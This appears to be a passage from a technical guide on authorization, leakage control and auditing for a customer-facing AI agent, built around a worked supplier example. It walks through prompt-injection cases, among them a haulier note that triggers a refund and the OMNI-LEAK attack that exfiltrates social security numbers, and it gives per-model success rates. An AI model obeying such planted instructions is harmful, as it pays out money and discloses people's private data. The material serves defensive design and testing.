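Pausing a task doesn't in itself authorize any action. AGNTCY quotes a rule from the working draft that forbids agents to treat the change of state as authorization for any particular operation. The draft also says that agents must not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. If Alder's manager approves a change of delivery address at ten o'clock, Harbor can't use that approval for another change at eleven unless the credential's issuer, an extension or Harbor's own implementation allows it. The protocol doesn't define how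 long an approval lasts, what it covers or how to revoke it, so Harbor has to decide these itself.

When an agent serves outsiders, who can give permission depends on the action. The protocol passes the permission request to the caller's side, which is right for some questions. Only Alder can say whether its manager wants a delivery address changed, so Harbor can pause the task until it receives the manager's signed statement from Alder's identity provider. But the $2,000 refund is Harbor's money, so a reply from Alder's agent that somebody has approved it is only a claim. The approval has to come from Harbor's refund clerk, through a channel that Alder can't write to.

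Meta's system failed in a similar way when it sent a recovery code to an address the requester had supplied. In both cases, the party that wants the action chooses who confirms it.

### Asking a person

When a call is neither clearly allowed nor clearly refused, the check can hold it until a person decides. Uchibeke's specification includes this third outcome, though his published implementation doesn't yet produce it. Hexgate and AGNTCY also offer it. AGNTCY sends a notification naming the caller, the agent and the tool to a registered device, and the call waits for a short time.

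To judge request 3, Harbor's clerk needs to see the order, the amount, the destination and the fact that the destination differs from the account on file. The tool's name alone would tell her only that Alder's agent wants a refund through Harbor's order agent, which is an ordinary request. Ordinary code should build her screen from the arguments of the call, because if the model writes the summary, the text that misled the model may also mislead the clerk.

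The approval also has to apply to one exact call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* ties the confirmation to a digest of the complete call, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. If the clerk approves $480 and the agent then submits $4,800, the digest no longer matches and the approval is void. A digest doesn't prevent the agent from submitting the identical call twice, so Harbor still needs ScopeGate's idempotency stage or an approval that works only once.

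Approval takes time, and how much depends mostly on how many calls Harbor sends to people. Suppose callers request 2,000 refunds a month and a clerk needs three minutes to approve each one. Approving all of them takes 100 hours a month. If Harbor sends the clerk only refunds above $500, and there are 100 of those, approval takes five hours. Alder's agent also has to wait, perhaps overnight, for something the portal does immediately.

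Sending everything to the clerk would probably also make her less careful. If only one refund in 200 is wrong, she may start approving them from habit. Harbor should therefore refuse requests that its rules clearly forbid instead of referring them to her. Otherwise, a caller could keep sending the same bad request until a tired clerk approves it. Request 3 is clearly forbidden, so Harbor should refuse it. Alder can change its bank account through a separate procedure and then ask for the refund.

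### The permitted call with the wrong purpose

Two calls to the refund tool both ask for $300 on Alder's order 17, paid to Alder's account on file, and in both the verified caller is Alder. In the first, Alder asked for the refund because a valve arrived cracked. In the second, Alder asked only for the order's status, and the instruction to pay came from the haulier's note.

A check that uses only the caller, the tool and the arguments must give the same answer in both cases, because those inputs are identical. Siu and colleagues make the general point that whether an action is secure depends on both the action and its context, including who authorized it and for what purpose. Their framework describes the information an ideal check would need, such as which piece of text led the model to take the action. They don't claim that anyone can supply this information perfectly, since it has to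 be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

Some systems approximate this check with a second model. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a model to judge each proposed call against what the authenticated user asked for. The judge can receive up to twelve recent tool calls and a label for each argument that records whether its value came from the user, a named tool or the agent's own model. It is instructed to deny any action that serves a goal the user didn't ask for. It would probably refuse the haulier's refund, but it is a model and can be wrong.

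*ActGov* (2026) uses an isolated model only to sort facts into fixed categories, such as where an argument came from, and then applies written rules to make the decision. A wrong label can still produce a wrong result, but the attacker's text can't change the rules.

Neither approach helps much on the direct route. In request 3 the account number comes from the authenticated user, so a judge that checks only whether the call matches the request will find a match. The judge is useful as an addition to Harbor's own rules.

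A declaration from Alder would also distinguish the two $300 refunds, since in the second case Alder declared only a status request. But Alder could request a refund and declare it correctly when the valve was never cracked. The caller, arguments and purpose would all match, so inspecting the call wouldn't show that the reason is false. Harbor can ask for the part back before it pays, or accept a few false claims, as it presumably did when people handled the refunds.

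## Controlling what the agent's answers reveal

A per-call check can stop a wrong refund because the payment takes effect only when the refund tool runs. But once the lookup tool has put a competitor's order into the model's input, any later sentence to Alder can reveal the price. Harbor can't block replies, because the agent's job is to answer callers, so it has to control what the replies reveal.

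Wrong disclosures are also harder to notice and undo. A refund to the wrong account shows up in Harbor's books, and the bank may recover the money. A reply that gives away a competitor's price looks like any other reply in the log. The competitor never sees it, and Alder has no reason to complain.

### Three places to stop request 2

Suppose Alder's agent asks what a competitor paid for a valve, part V-12. Harbor can stop the disclosure when the software fetches the data, while the data is in the model's input, or after the model has written its reply.

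At the fetch, the lookup tool takes the part number from the model and the customer's name from the token that Harbor's software verified:

```
SELECT price FROM orders
WHERE part = 'V-12'
AND customer = 'alder-works'
```

The query returns only the prices Alder itself paid, so the model has no other prices to reveal, even if a caller misleads it. When an agent writes its own database queries, a misled model could leave out the last line, which contains this condition, so the database has to add the condition to every query.

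Without the filter, the tool returns every customer's price for the valve, and Harbor relies on an instruction to keep other customers' prices confidential. As a last resort, a second program can read each draft reply and remove what Alder shouldn't see.

| Where Harbor stops request 2 | What it relies on | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the fetch | The verified caller and a rule in ordinary code | The agent can't use other customers' data even when that would be harmless |
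| In the model's input | The model's restraint | The model answers a well-phrased question |
| In the finished reply | The filter's ability to recognise the price | The reply says "ten percent less than you pay" |

### How well models hold information back

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested models' restraint in sharing information, using 265 invented workplace scenarios where a team shares a system of agents. Each scenario labels every fact by whether the task needs it and which team members may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, an agent needs to know that a colleague is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment. Nobody attacks the system, and the agents have instructions to put privacy first.

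When a single agent held every user's data, it revealed 36.8 percent of the facts it should have left out, averaged over eight models and counting any fact that appeared in at least one of three runs. When each user's agent held only that user's data and had to ask the others, the figure fell to 26.4 percent with a central coordinator and 19.0 percent without one. Among the agents that held everything, GPT-6 Astra revealed the least, at 19.3 percent, while Claude Fable 5.1, also a current model, revealed 40.3 percent.

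With all the data available, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed 0.2 percent of the personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9 percent of the facts that looked relevant and should have played no part in the decision. By this measure request 2 is a bad case, because the caller is asking for exactly the fact that must be withheld, the competitor's price. But "never reveal another customer's price" is a clearer rule than most of these scenarios offer, so Harbor's model would probably do better than the 42.9 percent figure suggests.

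Two systems that check the output cut the rate to about 6 percent, from 24.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol alone. But they also reduced the share of needed facts that survived, from 97.0 percent to 74.6 percent with one system and 77.9 percent with the other.

Splitting the data had a similar drawback. Averaged over the eight models, the single agent gathered 96 percent of the facts it needed, the coordinated agents 70 percent and the uncoordinated ones 57 percent. Those tasks required facts that belonged to colleagues, but for request 1, Alder's own rows contain everything the answer needs, so filtering at the fetch loses nothing. The filter is stricter than the split that Gupta and colleagues tested, because a colleague's agent might still hand over a fact when asked, while Harbor's database would not return it.

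### When the agent has to use a secret

Some tasks depend on information that the caller must not learn. Suppose Harbor lets its agent negotiate bulk prices and tells it the lowest price Harbor will accept.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 200 negotiations, each between three and seven agents with private facts that affect the outcome. Even with instructions naming the facts to protect, GPT-5 leaked 25.0 percent of them wholly or in part, compared with 35.1 percent without those instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7 percent with the instructions and 56.0 percent without them. (The abstract attributes GPT-5's higher figure to the explicit instructions, but the results table contradicts it.) Most of the leaks were hints, and GPT-5 disclosed only 5.0 percent of the protected facts in full, but even a hint can give the other side an advantage in a negotiation.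 Task scores also tended to rise with leakage, so an operator that tunes its agent to close deals may also make it leak more.

These models are about a year old, and GPT-5 did the scoring. Harbor can avoid depending on the current figure by keeping its lowest price from the model, so the model can't hint at it. A tool takes Alder's offer, compares it with that price in ordinary code, and returns "accept" or "decline".

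### Messages between agents

A filter on the final reply also misses what agents send one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Half of the scenarios included an attack. The typical scenario contained 29 sensitive fields, but the task needed only three. In each of 4,979 usable runs, a single agent did the task, and then a coordinator agent and a worker agent did it together.

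| Where unneeded sensitive data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final reply | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% |
| Messages between the agents | No such messages | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | No such memory | 46.7% |

In 41.7 percent of the runs, the two agents exposed data internally but did not leak it in their reply. In a smaller test with no attacks, a filter on replies cut leaks in replies from 48 percent to 1 percent, while the rate of internal exposure stayed at 31 percent.

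El Yagoubi and colleagues also report that 82 percent of the leaks they detected were paraphrases, such as "treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. The exact share is uncertain because their counts for this breakdown add up to only 226 leaks, far fewer than the number of runs that leaked. Still, the finding fits the problem with "ten percent less than you pay", which contains no price for a filter to match.

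The benchmark counts any unneeded field that passes between two agents of one system as a leak. That is stricter than Harbor needs for its own agents, because Alder hasn't learned anything yet if the order agent tells Harbor's shipping agent too much. But if the receiving agent belongs to the haulier, the same message is a disclosure to another company, and Harbor should treat it like a reply. When El Yagoubi and colleagues also filtered internal messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leaks fell from 31.5 to 2.4 percent and task completion fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent.

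### A filter that follows the wrong person's permissions

Filtering data when the agent fetches it limits the results to what one person may see, so it matters whose session the agent is using. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) found leaks in a system that already had this kind of access control.

In one system, a central agent passes work to one agent that queries a staff database and another that sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only while a user with the right permission is using the system, so the attacker can't get the numbers by asking. Instead, he plants text in the public table. When a permitted user later asks an innocent question that leads the database agent to read that table, the planted text misleads the agent into fetching the numbers under that user's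 permission, and the email agent sends them to the attacker.

Naik and colleagues ran this 3,000 times on each of five models. The results below are for an attacker who doesn't know how the database is laid out:

| Model | Average runs per successful theft |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | No theft succeeded |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No theft succeeded |

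The last two models, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were not immune. An attacker who knew the layout succeeded against o4-mini about once in 500 runs on the smallest database. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in this setup, but when the planted text asked for the numbers to go into the public table, it complied at rates from about one in 500 runs to one in 78. When Claude Sonnet 4 directed agents that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, thefts succeeded at rates from one in 16 runs to one in 6, because the smaller model had paraphrased the planted instruction and Claude Sonnet 4 no longer recognized it as suspicious.

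Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 500 could expose the data within five days at a company of 100 people, assuming each person asks one question a day that touches the planted text. Stronger models would lengthen that time, but the access control would still permit the theft, because the agent was using the permissions of a user who was entitled to see the numbers. The system had no check on where the emails could go and no limit tying the session to its task. Answering a question about one employee's department did not require opening the private table.

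The haulier's notes are more dangerous when Harbor's own staff use the agent, because a hijacked session could then read anything the employee is allowed to read, perhaps all 12,000 orders.

### When the filter removes too much

Alder's agent might ask whether other customers have reported cracks in the V-12 valve. Harbor would be glad to answer, but a filtered query returns none of those reports because they belong to other customers.

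Lifting the filter for this question would put every customer's complaints into a session with Alder. It is safer for somebody to review the reports beforehand and write a short notice without names, which the agent may read in any session. Gupta and colleagues tested something close to this on one set of tasks. They gave the model a cleaned version of each needed fact and marked the private details as private, and violations fell substantially. They call the condition idealised because somebody must already know which version is appropriate. A Harbor engineer can know that for a fault notice, but the agent will have to say that it can't help with questions nobody foresaw.

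### Refusals that confirm a record

Suppose Alder's agent asks whether a competitor has a delivery of valves due on Friday. If the answering agent says "I can't discuss that delivery" when there is one and "no such delivery" when there isn't, its refusal confirms that the delivery exists. Alder can then learn the competitor's schedule by asking about each day of the week.

Under the Agent2Agent protocol, according to AGNTCY, an agent must verify the caller's access before it runs any query that might reveal whether a task exists. A filter that limits the fetch to the caller's own orders has the same effect. The query returns an empty result whether or not a competitor's delivery exists, so the model gives the same answer in both cases.

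The reasons given for per-call denials need the same care. *DelegateGuard* records a precise reason for each denial and suggests that it can also help the agent plan its next step, but it assumes a trusted user. Harbor serves outside callers, so it should write "order belongs to another customer" in its log and give the model only "not found on this account". An honest customer who mistypes an order number then gets less help, which seems acceptable.

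### Memory, caches and reference numbers

Operators often save answers so that the agent doesn't have to repeat work. If Harbor's cache stores answers by question alone, a competitor who asks "What is the status of my latest order?" five minutes after Alder does will get the status of Alder's order. The filter doesn't run the second time because the software doesn't fetch anything. Storing each answer under both the verified caller and the question prevents this.

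Long-term memory causes a similar problem more gradually. Gupta and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol both private memories and a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted facts that the wrong user's agent could reach rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Harbor should keep a separate memory for each customer and let only reviewed notes, such as the fault notice, into a shared one.

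A caller can also use a handle, such as R-2207, the reference number for Alder's refund, to open another customer's records unless the server ties each handle to the verified user. Sequential numbers make this easy because a competitor who receives R-2208 can try R-2207, so the Model Context Protocol also recommends random handles that expire. Tying handles to users does not protect customers if Harbor's agent presents only its own service account, because the refund server then treats every customer as the same user.

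### Two permitted totals and one rival's price

Answers that are each harmless alone can also let a requester infer a private fact when combined. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies this across several agents, none of which reveals the fact itself.

Suppose Harbor lets its agent give sales totals to customers, provided that each total covers at least ten customers. Alder knows that its rival is Harbor's only customer in the town of Westport. Its agent asks for two totals for the V-12 valve in September:

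| Group | Customers | Valves | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole northern region | 12 | 1,000 | $96,000 |
| Northern region outside Westport | 11 | 700 | $69,000 |

Both answers satisfy Harbor's rule. Subtracting them leaves 300 valves and $27,000, so the rival paid

$27,000 / 300 = $90 per valve.

If Alder pays $100, it now knows what discount to demand. Harbor's agent never fetched the rival's order for Alder or mentioned the rival.

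Yes-or-no answers add up in the same way. If Harbor's lowest price is one of 64 whole-dollar amounts, and Alder can use the negotiation tool to check whether an offer is acceptable, Alder can find that price in six offers by halving the range each time. Harbor can make accepted offers binding and limit the number of offers on each purchase.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* proposes two defences. In one, each agent considers whether the requester might be assembling something harmful. In the other, the agents confer and vote on whether to block a question. Either may catch an obvious pattern, but both rely on models to judge questions that can look innocent, such as one about regional sales.

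### Information that belongs to no single row

Row permissions don't settle whether Alder may have such a total. Alder may not read the other customers' rows, so under the intersection rule the agent would refuse every total. To offer one, Harbor has to approve the result separately from the data behind it. *DelegateGuard* similarly concludes that limits on authority need to be combined with content monitoring and declassification, which is a deliberate decision to release particular information drawn from protected data. At Harbor, declassifying a total would mean adding it to the list of offered operations, with approval from whoever is responsible for prices.

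Ordinary code should calculate the figure and give the model only the result, since a model that adds up the rows itself has all of them in its input. Harbor then has several ways to make subtraction harder:

- **Fixed groups.** Harbor publishes totals for a few regions that don't overlap, and callers can't define their own. Alder then can't ask for the region without Westport.
- **Fixed dates.** A total that changes daily lets Alder subtract Monday's from Tuesday's. A monthly figure reveals much less.
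- **Rounding.** If Harbor rounds money to the nearest $5,000, the totals become $95,000 and $70,000. The difference is $25,000, give or take $5,000, so Alder learns only that the rival paid between about $67 and $100.

Harbor could also add random error to the totals, but Alder could ask the same question repeatedly and average the error out unless Harbor stored one answer and repeated it. Limiting the number of questions per caller helps less than it seems to, because two customers can share their answers.

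Even an average over all 400 customers can reveal one customer's price if that customer buys most of the product. If a single rival buys nine in ten of the V-12 valves, the average will be close to that rival's price no matter how many other customers it includes. Harbor should not publish an average for that valve.

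## Testing and auditing the finished arrangement

Harbor won't notice most failures unless it tests for them. The most useful test sends the same request from different callers and compares the results with the permission table. Suppose Alder and its competitor both ask for the price on order 17, which belongs to Alder. Only Alder should get it. If both get it, the agent's answer doesn't depend on who is asking, and Harbor is running rule A even if its design documents specify a different rule. If neither gets it, the agent protects the price from the competitor but wrongly refuses Alder.

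A test with one caller can't show why the agent refused a request. If the tester writes only as a competitor and the agent refuses, it may be restricting that caller's access, or the lookup tool may be down.

### The test grid

Harbor needs callers with four different entitlements: Alder, the competitor, a stranger with no account, and a Harbor refund clerk who uses the internal account. The agent in this test has six tools, and the tester writes three requests for each, or 18 in total. All four callers send every request, which makes 72 cases.

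| Tool | Ordinary request about Alder | Ordinary request about the competitor | Request outside the customer rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order lookup | Status of order 17 | Price on order 18 | Every order this month |
| Stock check | Is part V-12 in stock? | How many V-12 valves has the competitor reserved? | The whole stock table |
| Refund | $300 on order 17 | $300 on order 18 | $2,000 on order 17 |
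| Delivery date | Date for order 17 | Date for order 18 | A new address for order 17 |
| Login reset code | To Alder's address on file | To the competitor's address on file | For Alder's account, to a new address |
| Price offer | Alder's bid for 100 valves | A bid in the competitor's name | The lowest price Harbor accepts |

For the refund tool, the permission table predicts these results:

| Refund request | Alder | Competitor | Stranger | Refund clerk |
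| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 on order 17 | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| $300 on order 18 | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| $2,000 on order 17 | Hold for the clerk | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

Some rows should be the same for every caller. Harbor will send a reset code at anyone's request, but only to the address on file, so a tester who expects the agent to refuse the stranger would report a fault that doesn't exist.

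Someone other than the engineer who wrote the rules should fill in the expected results. She left the bank account out of Alder's refund rule, so she would probably expect the $480 refund to a new account to succeed, and the test would pass despite her mistake. Testers can also compare what the agent allows with what the customer portal allows. If the agent allows Alder something that the portal refuses, the list of offered operations should have an entry explaining the difference, and it has none for the $480 refund.

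The grid above wouldn't catch the mistake either, because its only refund outside the rules is the $2,000 one. Sorting arguments into classes keeps the number of cases manageable, but any value the tester didn't pick goes untested. Individual exceptions, such as the customer with a history of false claims, also need their own cases.

### Which cases need the model

The tester can first run all 72 cases without a model. A short script takes the model's place and proposes whatever call is requested, however improper, and the tester checks whether the ordinary code lets it run. Dantuluri and Sundi used a script in their LangGraph test because they wanted to test the limits on authority, not the model's behaviour.

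The script should also run each forbidden call once with the check switched off, against simulated payments. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) introduced ScopeGate in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* and tested it by sending the same payout call through LangChain's default path and then through ScopeGate. The call took effect only on the default path, so the refusal came from ScopeGate. Without the first run, a misspelt tool name would have remained a possible cause of the refusal.

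Each of these cases needs to run only once, because the code gives the same answer to the same input. The cases also run quickly, so Harbor can test every argument of every tool, with cases such as refunds of $500 and $500.01, an amount of NaN, four $500 refunds in a row on one order, and an account that isn't on file. These tests should reveal the missing bank account rule.

Only trials with the model can show whether "please sort out order 17" leads to the right tool call, and whether a reply leaks something the model was allowed to read. These trials therefore matter most for requests that should succeed and for the lookup tools. For refunds that the code refuses anyway, they mainly show how often the code has to block them. That count is still useful because it shows whether the run tested the check. If the model proposes no forbidden call in the whole run, a clean result is only evidence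 that the model avoids such calls.

The tester should judge each trial by which tool calls ran and which records reached the model's input, because a search of the replies would miss a price that the model had paraphrased.

Each test case needs several wordings because, as Reid and colleagues note, language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. Mellafe Zuvic tested two versions of an injected instruction, one that crudely asked for a forbidden action and one that presented the same action as a step the user's task required. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, attempted the action in 0 of 70 trials with the crude version and in 40 of 70 with the other. GLM-4.7's attempts rose from 13 of 46 trials to all 46.

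Harbor's ten wordings of each case should vary more than light paraphrases would. They should include a routine-looking request, an urgent one, one that claims a manager's approval, one spread over several messages and one in another language. Ten wordings for each of the 72 cases give the model 720 trials.

The grid covers only the direct route. To test the indirect route, the tester keeps Alder as the caller and changes what the agent reads. She sends Alder's requests once with an ordinary delivery note on order 17 and once with a note that contains an instruction. The tool calls should be the same both times.

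### What zero failures show

Suppose all 720 model trials are clean. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 720 trials the bound is 3/720, or about 0.4 percent.

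A run with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate of about one in 240 attempts. Harbor would need 3,000 clean trials to lower that upper bound to one in 1,000.

The 0.4 percent bound is also for the average failure rate over the whole grid. Each case has only ten trials, and passing all ten bounds its failure rate at about 26 percent (the 3/n shortcut gives 30 percent, a little high for so few trials). A case that fails one time in 20 would pass all ten trials 60 percent of the time.

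Published results with no failures look different after the same arithmetic:

| Result | Bound if the trials were independent | Why the bound is unreliable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive attacker against ScopeGate, 0 of 29 | 10% | The attacker built each attempt on the refusals before it |
| Prepared attempts against ScopeGate, 0 of 48 | 6% | The program's author chose them by hand |
| Crude injection against Gemma 3 12B, 0 of 70 | 4% | A different wording worked 40 times in 70 |
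| Forged tokens against Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, 0 of 200,000 | 0.0015% | The forgeries were random or altered tokens, not the work of a thief with a stolen identity |

The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of what Harbor will face. None of these are, and neither are Harbor's 720 trials, because its own staff wrote the wordings. An attacker's success rate may therefore be far above the bound.

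A failure rate is the wrong measure for ordinary code, because a given call gets through every time or never. An early version of ScopeGate let a NaN amount through, and it would have done so on every attempt, no matter how many normal amounts it had handled correctly. Mellafe Zuvic therefore describes both ScopeGate results as limited to the attempts made, and they are best read as a list of calls the program is known to refuse.

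Any result also applies only to the versions that Harbor tested. A new model, a changed tool description or an edited permission table means the tests need another run. The scripted cases take little enough effort to repeat after every change.

### What the log has to record

Testing covers what Harbor thought of in advance. For the rest it depends on a log from which an auditor can reconstruct why a call ran. Here is an entry for the $480 refund, once Harbor has corrected its rule:

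| Field | Entry | What the auditor learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved caller | Alder Works, by token | Who sent the request, and on what evidence |
| Party served | Alder Works; purchasing manager (claimed) | Whom the action was for, with claims marked as claims |
| Role given | User | How much weight the model gave the message |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, order 17, $480, account ending 9931 | What the model actually proposed |
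| Credential used | Token for Alder, order agent acting | Whose permissions the refund service could check |
| Rule applied | Own-order refund, version 12 | Why the software decided as it did |
| Result | Refused, account not on file | What happened |

Each entry also needs a time and a number that links it to the caller's message. For the indirect route, Harbor should list the records the model had read by then, or nobody will be able to trace a refund back to the haulier's note.

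Ordinary code has to write the log entries, since a misled model would give a misleading account of its actions. Dantuluri and Sundi require a log in which an auditor can trace every privileged action to a chain of delegation and detect later tampering. Because the log is sensitive, it should hold order numbers but not prices, and the agent that serves outsiders should have no access to it.

With such a log, the search for a confused deputy can start with one query:

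```
SELECT * FROM agent_log l
JOIN orders o ON l.order_no = o.order_no
WHERE l.result = 'ran'
AND (l.party_served <> o.customer
OR l.party_served IS NULL)
```

The query lists every call that touched an order belonging to somebody other than the party served. Some results will be legitimate, such as the work of Harbor's own clerks, but a written permission should account for each one. The last line is easy to forget, but without it the query would skip calls in which an agent had dropped the caller's name, because in SQL a comparison with a missing value is never true.

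Other patterns deserve a look as well:

- An outside caller started the session, but a later entry gives one of Harbor's own agents as the party served.
- The rule field says only that the service account had permission.
- Alder asked for an order's status, and the agent then tried to pay a refund.
- Refunds for several customers went to one bank account, or a refund closely followed a change of account details.
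- A caller received a string of refusals and then succeeded with nearly the same request.

None of these patterns proves misuse, since a customer may reword a request to fix a typing error. The third pattern is the most useful for detecting the indirect route, because the query wouldn't show the haulier's $300 refund on Alder's own order.

### Criteria an auditor can use now

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, ranks "excessive agency" third on its list of risks for applications built around language models. Practitioners' votes made up 75 percent of the weighting, and 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest. Prompt injection stayed first although few of the recorded incidents involve it. The project's leaders attribute the low number to how hard companies work to block it. That is plausible, but as with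 clean test runs, few recorded failures can mean either good defences or poor record-keeping.

The project's leaders say that once a model can call tools, the risk belongs to the other list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December. The entry that matters most to Harbor is ASI03, identity and privilege abuse. In its summary of the entry, the security company Aikido includes confused deputies among the examples and lists the remedies as short-lived credentials, permissions scoped to the task, separate identities for agents, and a policy that authorizes every action. An operator could satisfy that wording with rule A, by checking each call against the agent's permissions alone. Harbor's auditor should therefore read "authorizes" as "authorizes for this caller".

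OWASP is also moving from lists of risks towards controls. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the Agent Control Standard, which defines the points where an agent platform must let outside policies intervene. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* says operators should be able to see what an agent is, what it can access, what it did and why. Harbor's log records all of this and the party served. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* gives builders guidance on identity and access controls and on assurance testing.

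Government guidance comes closest to describing Harbor's problem. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to maintain continuous visibility and assurance. CISA (2026), a co-author, lists privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the risks. According to TechInformed, the guidance describes a confused deputy in which someone with few privileges manipulates a trusted agent into doing what they couldn't do directly, and the audit log may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's identity. The paired-caller test checks for the manipulation, and the "party served" field addresses the misleading log. Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, reads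 the guidance as asking operators to treat each agent as a distinct principal with least privilege. That gives the agent its own identity but doesn't by itself include the caller's.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by NIST, the US standards institute, alongside the entry. Under the NIST document's approach, systems decide access resource by resource and don't trust a request merely because it comes from inside the company's network. The document also warns that an attacker might trick an automated agent into a task that the attacker has no privilege to perform. It predates agents like Harbor's, so an auditor has to work out what it implies for a caller from another company.

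Harbor decides whether Alder may ask about stock, so no general list can settle that question. An auditor can use these documents to choose her questions and take the right answers from Harbor's permission table. She might pick 20 calls from last month, half of them returned by the query above, and ask Harbor to justify each one using only the log and the table. If Harbor's engineer has to explain a call from memory, the auditor has a finding to report, even if the call was harmless.
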